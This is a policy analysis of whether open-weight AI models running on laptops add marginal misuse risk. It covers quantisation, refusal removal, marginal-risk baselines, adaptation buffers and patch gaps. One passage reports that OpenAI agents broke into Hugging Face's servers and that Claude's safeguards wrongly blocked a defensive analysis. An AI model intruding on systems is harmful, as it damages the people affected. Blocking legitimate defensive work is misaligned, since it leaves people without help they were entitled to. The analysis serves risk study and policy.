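# The argument that past-frontier AI on local machines adds little marginal risk

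## What the argument claims, and the background it needs

Abilities that once existed only in the largest commercial AI systems tend to appear some months later in models that anyone can download and run on a good home computer. People disagree about how much danger this adds. One argument holds that it adds little, because by then defenders have had time to prepare, serious weapons still require things that no text supplies, and people with bad intentions already had other tools. The argument concerns marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it, and its proponents do not claim that downloadable models are harmless. It applies only to past-frontier capabilities, meaning abilities that the most capable models in existence (the frontier) first showed some months or years earlier.

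In December 2024, OpenAI's o1, which users could reach only through OpenAI's servers, scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In July 2025, the research arm of the South Korean company LG released EXAONE 4.0 32B, which scored 74% and was small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500. The research institute Epoch AI compared such scores and found that models of this size usually trail the frontier by six to twelve months. It warned that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests.

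*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports a test more relevant to weapons than science questions are. Before OpenAI released its downloadable model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on practical know-how and troubleshooting in hazardous biology. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier hosted model. A top-end laptop can run gpt-oss-120b.

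### Weights and memory

An AI model's weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts to store what the model learns. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and run or modify the model. Users can access a hosted model only through its provider's servers, so the provider can monitor their use and cut them off.

A finished model can run without the data centre that training requires. Shivam explains in *Perplexity may have a way to run LLMs on consumer hardware* that a model writes its reply one word at a time and reads from memory at every step. A home user therefore needs enough fast memory to hold the model's weights, and the speed at which the chip reads them determines how quickly the words appear.

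Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits (two bytes), so a model with 30 billion weights takes up about 60 GB, more than any gaming card holds. Quantisation makes the model smaller by rounding each weight to fewer bits. Meta's open-weight Muse Glimmer, released in August 2026, has about 30 billion weights. According to the newsletter *Agents Leave the Cloud*, Meta's 4-bit version takes up under 20 GB, down from over 55 GB, and Meta reports a loss of accuracy below 1%.

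Epoch AI estimates the memory a model needs on a graphics card by adding up its weights, its running record of the conversation, and some software overhead. A weight stored at 4 bits takes about 0.54 bytes in practice. A card sold as 24 GB has about 22.4 GiB (the binary unit in which software counts memory), which is just enough for a model with 27 billion weights: 13.6 GiB for the weights, 6.6 for a conversation of some 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 2 for overhead. A 32 GB card can hold a model with up to about 40 billion weights. The largest model that fits would be smaller for long jobs, since an answer of 20,000 tokens would push the conversation record to around 15 GiB.

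Mixture-of-experts models help in another way, by using only a small selection of their weights for each token. All the weights still have to be stored, but the chip reads far fewer per token. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compares speeds on a top-end MacBook. A conventional model with 70 billion weights has to read about 40 GB per token and generates 8 to 12 tokens a second. The mixture-of-experts model gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion weights but activates 5.1 billion per token, and it generates 40 to 60 tokens a second.

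Some developers are also trying to get around the storage limit. Ferreira (2026), in *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model*, reported that a 1.5-terabyte model had run slowly with 25 GB of memory, so nearly all of it must have stayed on disk at any moment. In November, Edge0 (2026) announced a model with 145 billion weights that, according to the company, peaks at 29 GB on a compatible laptop and writes more than 80 tokens a second. At 4 bits, the weights alone would take about 78 GB, so the claim implies either much coarser rounding or a model that is mostly out of memory while it runs. The claim deserves some caution until outsiders reproduce the result.

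### Why newer small models match older large ones

The Hugging Face post holds the hardware fixed and asks what the best model for it could do. The most expensive MacBook Pro had 128 GB of memory in May 2024 and still had 128 GB in May 2026. Over those two years the best open-weight model that fitted on it went from 10 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests. (The scores belong to the full-precision versions. The post's estimate is that a laptop copy at 4 bits loses one to three points.)

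Part of the gain comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from its closed flagship, Muse Spark 1.2, by training it to match the probabilities that the larger model gives to each possible next word. This carries over more of the larger model's behaviour than training on its finished text would. Thinking Machines used a related method for Inkling 2 Mini, an open-weight model from November 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim*, the company removed two-thirds of the model's experts during training, then retrained what was left on a trillion tokens from a larger internal model.

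Better training for step-by-step reasoning accounts for some of the rest. Qwen3.6 27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, takes up 15 GB at 4 bits per weight and scored 46 on the same index, one point below a model with ten times as many weights. Inkling 2 Mini also performs better for its size because it runs its middle layers three times per token. In its developer's tests, a version without these loops needed 2.4 times as much computation at run time to perform as well.

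Facts are harder to fit into a small file. According to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), how much a model knows depends mostly on its total number of weights, and extra loops did not improve scores on knowledge tests. The company compensates by having the model search and use other tools, which does not help on an offline machine.

Public tests may also overstate how far open-weight models have caught up. When Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index in October so that 60% rested on private test sets or held-out answers, the gap between the best hosted model and the best open-weight one grew from 3 points to 12, even with a model whose weights were not yet released counted as open-weight. The firm changed several of the tests at the same time, so the private tests and answers may not explain the whole increase.

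### Three tiers of hardware

"Running it locally" covers machines that differ enormously in what they can hold.

An ordinary laptop has perhaps 16 GB of memory, some of which the operating system and other programs need. *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026* (2026) reports a developer's tests of Google's Gemma 4 on his own MacBook and recommends the smallest version he tested for a 16 GB machine. With its reasoning mode on, that version passed 82 of 87 checks on routine jobs such as pulling data out of sentences and writing short functions. It did worse on text-matching patterns, getting 3 of 6 right, and on arithmetic and logic problems, getting 9 of 12 right. This is one person's small test, but it gives an idea of what a model on an ordinary laptop can do.

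The next tier is high-end consumer machines, meaning desktops with a 24 or 32 GB graphics card and laptops with 32 to 128 GB of memory. Inkling 2 Mini, which takes up about 20 GB, fits in this tier. iXBT's *20 ГБ и ноутбук* (2026) gives the company's minimum for a Mac as 32 GB. On a flight, its makers ran it offline on a 48 GB MacBook Pro, and it wrote a playable flight simulator in a few minutes. At the top of this tier, a 128 GB laptop can hold DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model with 284 billion weights, in a version that a volunteer compressed to about 81 GB. A laptop-class model is one that runs at usable speed on a single consumer computer or graphics card, so the term covers both this tier and ordinary laptops.

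Larger open-weight models need a server, which a person or company can buy or rent. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) describes a model with 594 billion weights, which would take up about 320 GB even at 4 bits each. The company at first offered it only through its own service and planned to publish the weights after outside safety testing. Someone who runs such a model on a rented server can alter it as freely as a laptop owner can alter a smaller one, and the developer does not see the requests. The strongest open-weight models need a server, and they trail the frontier by less than laptop-class models do. By Epoch AI's measure, they have been four months behind on average since January 2026.

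### Which safeguards travel with the weights

Developers train most models, open and hosted, to decline requests for help with things like weapons or drugs. This refusal training changes the model's weights, so every copy of the weights includes it, but anyone who has a copy can change the weights again. Modifying an open-weight model so that it stops declining is called refusal removal, and hobbyists call the usual method "abliteration". CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that searching Hugging Face for "abliterated" returned more than 8,000 models.

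Provider-side safeguards operate outside the model. A provider can monitor how customers use its servers, run classifiers (separate programs that scan requests and answers for dangerous content) and ban accounts. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used its hosted model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It could discover this, ban and report the accounts and strengthen its safeguards because the traffic went through its own systems. A downloaded model comes with none of these provider-side safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also treats open-weight releases as irreversible. Developers cannot recall the files, so a safeguard that proves too weak stays weak in every copy already downloaded.

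### Flaws, exploits and patches

Much of the argument about cyberattacks turns on three terms.

A software flaw is a mistake in a program that lets someone make it do things its developers did not intend. Large programs contain many, and some go unnoticed for years.

An exploit is a working method of using a flaw to attack a system. Turning a known flaw into an exploit that works reliably on real machines has traditionally taken skill and time.

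A patch is a change to a program that removes a flaw. It protects a computer only once it is installed, and attackers can learn from a published patch where the flaw was. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming publicly visible and its reaching users' machines.

According to an October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned public security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before the fixes had reached users.

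### The five premises

The case for low marginal risk rests on five premises. As its supporters would put them:

1. Defenders adapt first. Hosted frontier models show a new ability months before it reaches personal computers, and defenders can use that adaptation window to fix systems and prepare.
2. Materials and tacit knowledge are the bottleneck for serious weapons. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and mentoring and that written instructions do not fully convey, so a model that produces better text leaves the hardest part undone.
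3. The worst abilities stay at the frontier. The most dangerous tasks need the newest models, and their providers keep those on their own servers.
4. People can misuse hosted models anyway. A determined attacker can find a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer what it was trained to decline, so a local copy gives him little that he lacked.
5. Local models bring offsetting benefits. They help defenders, keep private data private and go on working when a provider withdraws its service.

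The premises about defenders, materials and the frontier are all reasons to think that a past-frontier model on a home computer can do only limited damage. The premise about hosted models is that much of the damage would have happened without the local copy, which could be true even if the damage were large. The benefits are then weighed against whatever harm is left.

Supporters can point to recent events as evidence for several of the argument's premises. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, and the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing. The argument relies on roughly this sequence, in which defenders get a capability before the public does. On the misuse of hosted models, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues that restricting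 open weights may undermine safety, cites a finding that sophisticated attackers frequently get past current defences. And when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, the safeguards on Claude models misclassified Hugging Face's analysis of the attack as an attack, and the company turned to open-weight models to help with the investigation.

In a letter that same month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, argued for the benefits of open weights and urged policymakers not to prohibit them. They conceded that the models carry "real and distinct risks". Anthropic did not sign. Days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the idea that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and wrote that the opposite seemed at least as likely. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts that in 2024 the US National Telecommunications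 and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor the models and act as they improved.

The argument covers three kinds of harm: cyberattacks, biological weapons, and fraud and abusive imagery, such as scams that use a cloned voice or sexual pictures of real people made without their consent. Its premises do not apply equally to all three. Materials and laboratory skill matter for making a biological weapon, but not for writing an exploit or faking a voice. An adaptation window is most useful where defenders have something to fix, as they do with software. It helps less when someone's face appears in a fabricated picture, because that person has nothing to patch.

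## What marginal risk means and what it is measured against

The marginal risk of releasing a model is the harm expected after the release minus the harm expected without it. Nobody can observe the second amount, so every estimate depends on what the analyst assumes people would have used instead. Two analysts can agree about everything a downloadable model can do and still disagree about its marginal risk, because one assumes an attacker would otherwise use a search engine and the other assumes a jailbroken chatbot.

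### Six steps, worked on phishing

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to make these assumptions explicit. Their six-step analysis draws on threat modelling, the computer security practice of writing down who might attack a system, and how, before deciding what to protect. Among other cases, they graded a 2023 paper by Hazell on spear phishing (fraudulent emails tailored to the recipient) against each step.

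The analyst first identifies who would do the harm, with what resources, and how. Hazell clearly describes low-skilled criminals who plan a campaign and use a language model to write the emails.

The analyst next needs to estimate the risk that exists without open models. Criminals sent phishing emails long before language models could write them, so for phishing this means finding out how much damage those emails already do. Hazell gave examples of successful scams but did not estimate the harm they do to society, so Kapoor and colleagues gave him partial credit.

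The third step covers existing defences. Email providers and operating systems filter suspicious messages, and these filters can catch a phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it. They may therefore already deal with much of the new threat. Hazell said little about how well these defences work.

It makes sense to look for evidence of added risk only after that. For phishing, the evidence would have to show that emails written with an open model get past filters that stop ordinary phishing emails, or that cheaper writing leads to more victims. Hazell did not analyse whether open models help criminals get around filters.

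In the fifth step, the analyst assesses how easily defenders could deal with whatever risk is left, since they can improve their tools too. Hazell discussed using AI to defend against phishing, but not how robust the current protections are or whether anyone needs better ones. Finally, the analyst lists uncertainties and assumptions. Two assumptions matter a lot here, and Hazell examined neither. One is that existing filters will fail. The other is that writing the emails was a serious expense before AI. If criminals could already write them cheaply, making the writing cheaper changes little.

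His paper makes a good case that a language model can help criminals send tailored scams in bulk, but it leaves open whether releasing a model's weights would increase fraud.

Kapoor and colleagues graded one study for each of seven kinds of misuse and found a complete analysis in only one, on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Four of the others, on phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, contained no evidence of marginal risk. In their own preliminary analyses, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent.

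The paper's sample is small, and some of the studies in it were not designed to compare open models with anything. Several of its 25 authors also worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. The paper says that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but that on its own it does not show an increased risk. Supporters of the low-risk argument need stronger evidence, which would show that the increase is small. Studies that made no comparison help them no more than they help their opponents.

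The low rating for flaw-finding depends on three stated assumptions: defenders keep better access to the best tools, they invest in using them, and the balance between attack and defence does not change dramatically as models improve. The six steps provide no way to weigh a release's benefits against its risks, and they cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

### Four baselines, four answers

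Kapoor and colleagues allowed for several points of comparison and warned against assuming that a hosted model is safe just because its provider controls it. An example shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Suppose 100 inexperienced scammers each try to run a phishing campaign using a newly released open-weight model with its refusals removed, and 36 succeed. The table gives made-up results for the tools they might have used instead.

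| What the 100 scammers would otherwise use | How many succeed with it | Successes the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 10 | 26 |
| Best hosted model, with refusals working | 12 | 24 |
| Best open-weight model already released | 30 | 6 |
| Best hosted model, jailbroken | 44 | none |

In practice, people use the best tool they can get, so a realistic baseline combines the rows. Suppose a quarter of the scammers can jailbreak the hosted model and keep their accounts, while the rest use the older open-weight model. Without the new release, 33.5 of the 100 succeed on average (11 from the first group and 22.5 from the second). With it, the first group stays with the hosted model and the second switches, which raises the total by 4.5 to 38.

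The table keeps the number of scammers fixed at 100. A model that no provider can cut off might draw more people into scamming or let the same people continue for longer, and comparing success rates would not measure either effect.

Studies of uplift for weapons and cyberattacks usually compare a model with an internet search, according to Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. They thought it could also be useful to compare a new model with other models, as OpenAI did when it compared its open model with rivals, but they opposed using this as the only comparison, because a provider can quickly withdraw a hosted model but not an open-weight one. In the example, if the provider fixed the jailbreak a month after the release, then without the release all 100 scammers would have had to rely on the older open-weight model,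 so the release would have added 6 successes instead of 4.5.

The baseline also affects what an experiment can detect. By the standard formula, a study needs about 40 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 10% and 36%. To detect the difference between 30% and 36%, it needs about 960. A trial of ordinary size that compares a new model with the previous one will therefore often miss a real effect. Raman and colleagues recommend running a larger study whenever the margin of error includes the level of risk the analyst has called intolerable.

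The premise that people can misuse hosted models anyway assumes that the bottom row is the right comparison. If the premise means that every attacker can always jailbreak the best hosted model, it proves too much. A past-frontier model is by definition weaker than the best hosted model, so no past-frontier release would ever add risk, however dangerous the model was in absolute terms. The premise is more believable as a claim about how many attackers can jailbreak hosted models and for how long.

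Another baseline for laptop-class models is the larger open-weight models that often have the same abilities earlier. Anyone with some money and skill can run those on a rented server. For such a person, the laptop version adds lower costs and a machine that no hosting company can shut down. It adds more for someone who would never have managed to run the server.

### Official uses of the idea

Governments and their advisers quickly took up the idea of marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by independent experts to inform policymakers, listed evidence of marginal risk among what regulators of open models would need, and noted that most research did not evaluate it. The report added that risk could fall as well as rise over time, for example if AI produced better defences.

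The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents marginal risk as one way to judge open releases, but describes it as complex to estimate and dependent on context. It also warns that small increases in risk from successive releases can compound into a large one, even if each looks acceptable when it happens. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the report's advisory panel, but the writers had full discretion over its content, and it does not set any government's policy.

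The idea had already shaped a policy decision in the United States. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) called for a report on models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, produced *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) in response. A summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), describes the method as a "marginal risk analysis", meaning that NTIA considered the risks specific to open weights and not AI risks in general. In its fact sheet, NTIA (2024) advised monitoring open weights but not restricting them, and it applied this advice only to "currently available systems".

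Those last words limit how far anyone can rely on the conclusion today. The agency was judging the models of July 2024, and the open-weight models that fit on a high-end laptop have improved a great deal since then.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) recount in *Beyond the Binary* that President Trump rescinded the order behind the NTIA report in January 2025. They found that by July the US had voluntary guidelines but no enforceable framework specifically for open-weight models. The industry also had no common standard for deciding when to release weights, so one company could publish a model that another would have considered too dangerous. They criticized the lack of advance tracking and evaluation as well, because people might learn that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold only after someone had misused it. NTIA had advised against restrictions on the understanding that the government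 would monitor the risks, so a lack of tracking weakens the case for leaving open-weight models unrestricted.

### Baseline drift

The main objection to basing policy on marginal risk is that small increases can add up. If each release is acceptable as long as it is not much worse than the last, every increase can look small while the total risk grows without limit. Raman and colleagues call this a "slippery slope" and say that decisions about open-weight releases should not rest on comparisons with the previous open-weight release.

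Suppose a regulator blocks any release that would raise expected losses from phishing by more than 20% over their level after the previous release. If each new model raises them by 15%, every model passes, and after ten releases expected losses are about four times (1.15¹⁰) what they were at the start.

Now suppose the regulator compares every release with losses on the starting date, and allows a total increase of up to 50%. The first two releases bring losses to 1.32 times the original level and pass. The third fails because it would bring them to 1.52 times that level.

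This calculation leaves out defenders. If better filters and better-informed users cut losses by 10% between releases, losses grow by only 3.5% per release (1.15 × 0.9 = 1.035), and after ten releases they are 41% above the original level instead of 305%. With a cut of about 13% between releases, they would not grow. The same drift is therefore much more serious for a harm with no good defences than for one where defenders are keeping up.

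Someone who prefers the moving baseline can fairly reply that it describes what the current decision will change. The first nine releases will still be on people's hard drives if the tenth is blocked, so if the tenth is only slightly better than the ninth, blocking it prevents only a little additional harm. This is correct about a single decision, but the regulator is also choosing a rule for all future decisions, and the 20% rule lets losses grow fourfold without anyone deciding whether that is acceptable.

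One way to stop the baseline from drifting is to fix a date, say 1 January 2023, and compare every release with what people could do then. Uplift studies usually compare AI access with web search, which has the advantage of coming close to a fixed baseline. But search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, so a control group with only web search may have more help in 2026 than in 2023. A study with a fixed date would have to block those answers and recent pages about AI-assisted methods.

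If risk is measured from a fixed date, almost every capable model would fail the test after a few years, including models no better than those people already have. Blocking these would protect nobody and lose whatever benefits they offer. A fixed date also works poorly if only one developer adopts it, because a rival can publish something similar the next month. It is more sensible to make both comparisons and use them for different decisions. The total added risk since the fixed date would indicate how much to spend on defences and whether the whole series of releases is becoming intolerable. The comparison with what is already available would indicate what blocking the next model would achieve.

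Another option is a limit on absolute ability, which does not change when a new model comes out. Raman and colleagues suggest that thresholds for open-weight models should be well below the level of a human expert, perhaps halfway to it, because their safeguards are unreliable.

### Precautions scaled to the frontier

The Chinese AI developer Z.AI and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It sets a developer's precautions according to how its model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive testing before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards. A model that matches them needs standardised tests and shared safety guidance. A model well below them needs only lighter measures, such as simplified testing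 and self-governance by the developer community.

Most past-frontier models for home computers would come under the lightest rules, which is roughly what the argument for low marginal risk recommends. Both have the problem of a moving baseline, because a model can be well below the frontier of 2026 and still be more capable than anything that existed in 2024. If the frontier moves quickly enough, the lightest rules will eventually cover abilities that would once have required the strictest ones. Z.AI publishes open-weight models, including GLM-5.3, so it also has a commercial interest in light rules for models behind the frontier.

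Tse and colleagues include some protection against drift. They warn that small increases in risk can compound, and want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. They also set red lines, meaning unacceptable outcomes in areas such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and say a developer should suspend or postpone the release of any model that crosses one. To check for this, developers should test what a well-resourced attacker could get the model to do by retraining it, as well as how it behaves as released. The threshold can still move because it depends partly on how well society can absorb the harm at the time of release. A model that would be too dangerous to publish this year might become acceptable once defenders have had time to prepare.

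## How a delay before wide availability could protect people: the theory

How much the time to prepare is worth depends on the kind of harm and on how fast ordinary organisations get things fixed.

### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare. Toner shares the fear that advanced AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that some people would attempt them. But she disagrees that the answer is nonproliferation, by which she means indefinitely keeping dangerous models from spreading.

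Toner's reason is that the cost of training the very best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any given model falls quickly. Governments can realistically keep track of the frontier, since few companies can afford to train models there. Models that can help a novice hack a power grid are harder to track, because more people can afford one every year, and they stay just as dangerous after the frontier has moved on. Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks an ability often takes only a couple of years to go from a world-class computing cluster to a gaming chip in a laptop. Epoch AI estimates a shorter lag of six to twelve months for models on a single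 gaming card.

A buffer begins when someone can clearly forecast an ability and ends when the ability is widely available. Developers can lengthen it by keeping new frontier models private for a while, which Toner supports, and researchers can do so by spotting dangerous abilities sooner. When OpenAI reported that its Deep Research system was close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, Toner concluded that the buffer for that ability had already started.

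Toner suggests some ways to use the time. Governments could help the companies that run power and water systems to rework their security, and plan for recovery after a major attack. Against biological threats, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and fund vaccines that work against many pathogens. Most of these measures do not involve AI. Toner notes that she is not an expert in either field.

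She does not promise that it would work. The buffer could be too short, or the changes too hard to make. Someone might also discover a technique that makes models already on people's machines much better at hacking. This is a particular problem for downloadable models, because a better way of using an old model might reach home users and frontier companies at about the same time, leaving no buffer.

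### Why the leaders usually get there first

The buffer exists because large companies tend to reach new abilities before anyone else. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why their lead can continue even as training gets cheaper. It models performance as p = f(i), where i is the money spent on training compute. Better chips and algorithms raise f over time, which has two consequences.

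Under the access effect, the cost of reaching a given performance falls. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Under the performance effect, the model that a given budget can buy improves. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe had already described the same two effects for training data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020).

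An example with invented numbers shows how the effects combine. Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million on training, a mid-sized company $10 million and a group of hobbyists $1 million, and that training becomes ten times more efficient each year. If the laboratory can barely train a model with some dangerous ability today, the company will be able to do so after one year and the hobbyists after two. By then, the laboratory's $100 million will buy what would have cost $10 billion at the start. The laboratory will still be ahead because efficiency will have improved by the same factor for all three.

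In practice, leading developers have also increased their spending. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Pilz and colleagues conclude that large developers will probably be the first to discover most dangerous abilities, and could use their stronger models to protect people from weaker models released later. For example, a laboratory might find and fix software flaws before anyone can use a weaker model to exploit them.

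They also describe cases where this doesn't hold. Performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so bigger budgets have improved results little since. Near a ceiling, smaller developers catch up, although a leader with more computers can still run more copies of its model. Small specialised models are another exception. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much computation to train as GPT-3, so a small laboratory could be the first to train a dangerous biological tool. A large developer also may not notice what its model can do until the public has it.

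The basic version of their argument also assumes that people can use only the models they train themselves. Laptop users instead wait for a company to publish a model that fits on their machines, as Meta did with Muse Glimmer. The lag for home computers therefore depends on the decisions of a fairly small number of companies as well as on falling costs, and one company's change of policy could shorten it considerably.

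### Relative and absolute harms

Having the stronger model helps a defender only against relative harms, where the danger depends on the difference between the attacker's tools and the defender's. Other harms are absolute, meaning that a fixed level of ability is dangerous whatever tools anyone else has.

An attacker's success in finding flaws in a widely used program depends mostly on how their model compares with the developers' model. If the developers have already used a better model to find and fix flaws, an attacker with last year's model will probably find few left to exploit. Spam filtering is similar, because filters can improve along with the messages they have to catch.

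A fabricated sexual image of a real person is an absolute harm, because someone else's better image generator doesn't help the victim. Pilz and colleagues give a biological example in which even a very capable protein predictor might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. Instructions for growing a known pathogen remain just as accurate even if a newer model could write better ones.

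Toner considers the suggestion that a frontier model could always defend against anything less advanced, for instance by using its medical knowledge to develop vaccines against viruses designed with the previous generation of models. She thinks this can work to some extent in some cases. A vaccine would still need trials and factories, even if a better model helped develop it.

The distinction also applies to cyberattacks. Once a patch exists, a hospital server that nobody has updated is vulnerable to an attacker with a two-year-old model, even if a much stronger model exists elsewhere. The defender's lead protects a machine only after someone has used it to repair that machine. The low-risk argument is therefore strongest for software that updates itself and much weaker for equipment that its owners rarely update.

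### Where defenders can intervene

When a better model doesn't help defenders, they have to find other ways to reduce harm. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the route to harm into five steps: a developer creates an ability, the ability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes some initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Refusal training and keeping a model on its provider's servers act on the early steps. Adaptation, as the paper defines it, means reducing the expected damage while taking as given which abilities exist and who has them. The framework therefore suits models that are already on people's hard drives.

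They divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy, which act at different points in the chain. In their example, criminals use AI to write phishing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, planning to sell the company's secrets to a foreign state. Avoidance makes the attempt less likely or more difficult. The company could make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and the government could make the threat of punishment more credible. Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed. For instance, the company could limit sensitive files to a few people who need a colleague's approval to open them. Remedy limits the damage afterwards. The company could keep some false documents on its servers so that the buyer cannot trust the stolen files, and the government could discourage staff with practical know-how from going to work for the foreign state.

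Remedies for attacks on infrastructure include backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting an electricity grid. These work regardless of which model, if any, the attacker used. The threat of punishment probably deters attackers who use local models less than those who use hosted ones, because no provider has a record of what a local user asked.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which society assesses a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and checks whether it worked. They call the capacity to keep doing this "resilience." Early information gives society more time to go through this cycle. For example, two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, anticipated AI tools that find software flaws and invested in hardening infrastructure before those tools had spread widely.

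The cycle can also stall when experts already know what to do. Measures against smoking took decades after its dangers were widely understood. People outside the expert community may not know about a risk, the organisations that ought to act may lack money or staff, and some responses need several countries to cooperate. A lag of a few months leaves little time to overcome these obstacles unless most of the work is done before the new ability appears.

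### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula shows how the length of the lag interacts with the speed of repair. Suppose a frontier model becomes able to find a certain software flaw, and the same ability reaches home computers L months later. The share of affected systems still exposed at that point is

e = f + (1 − f) × 2^(−(L − d)/h)

The time defenders need to find the flaw is d, counted from when the frontier model first has the ability. The half-life of repair, h, is the time in which owners fix half of the repairable systems that are still exposed. The share of systems that nobody ever repairs is f. The formula applies when L is at least d; if L is shorter, every system is exposed. The model is simplified, and the values below are illustrations, not measurements.

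If d = 2 months, h = 3 months and f = 0.1, a lag of 12 months leaves ten months for repairs, or three and a third half-lives. About 10% of the repairable systems are then still exposed. Including the tenth of systems that nobody repairs, about 19% of all systems are exposed. A lag of 4 months leaves only two months for repairs, and about 67% of all systems are still exposed.

The half-life matters as much as the lag. This table keeps d and f as they were.

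| Half-life of repair | Exposed after a 4-month lag | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 33% | 16% | 10% |
| 3 months | 67% | 46% | 19% |
| 12 months | 90% | 81% | 61% |

A browser that updates itself might belong near the top of the table, and specialised equipment that needs testing before every update might belong near the bottom. Most systems in the slow group are still exposed even after a year's warning.

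Finding the flaw sooner helps most when the lag is short. With a 4-month lag and a 3-month half-life, cutting d from two months to two weeks reduces exposure from 67% to about 50%. If the developer instead keeps the discovery secret for two more months, d rises to four months and every system is still exposed when the ability becomes widespread. Pilz and colleagues similarly measure the critical period from when a laboratory discloses a dangerous ability.

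No delay can reduce exposure below f. If nobody ever repairs 30% of the systems, a 12-month lag leaves 37% exposed, and an endless one would still leave 30%. The systems that nobody repairs need other protection, such as disconnecting them from the internet or replacing them.

The formula leaves out several factors that could raise or lower the risk. For example, it covers only a fixed set of old flaws, but programmers write new ones every day. Once an ability is widely available, the delay doesn't protect against new flaws, because attackers can look for them as soon as the software ships. Developers can still protect their users by checking the code with the best model they can get before releasing it, so for new software, checking first matters more than the delay.

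It also leaves out what attackers can learn during the patch gap, and it measures the share of systems exposed, not the number of successful attacks. If wide availability brought ten times as many attackers, 19% exposure could mean nearly twice as many successes as the original attackers would have had against completely unprotected systems. Attackers can also target the systems that are slowest to be repaired, so an average across all systems may understate the risk.

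Finally, the formula covers only one ability at a time. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) uses "adaptation lag" to mean safety and governance measures falling behind quickly changing abilities, and warns that the lag could become much worse if AI development speeds up. If another dangerous ability arrives every few months, the same security teams must handle overlapping windows, and h will probably rise.

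### When the delay goes to waste

The delay protects people only if defenders have access to the new tools, a defence exists, and somebody puts it in place.

Keeping a model private also keeps it from most defenders, which complicates the case for restricting access. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models a race in which capable attackers and ordinary defenders both look for substitutes while a developer restricts a model, for example by stealing the weights, buying access through an intermediary or using a rival's release. In his baseline case, attackers need about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43, so the restriction delays defenders longer than attackers.

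A developer can try to avoid this by giving selected defenders early access. Commey calculates the chance that such a defender finishes deploying protection before capable attackers find a substitute and before the public release:

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ))

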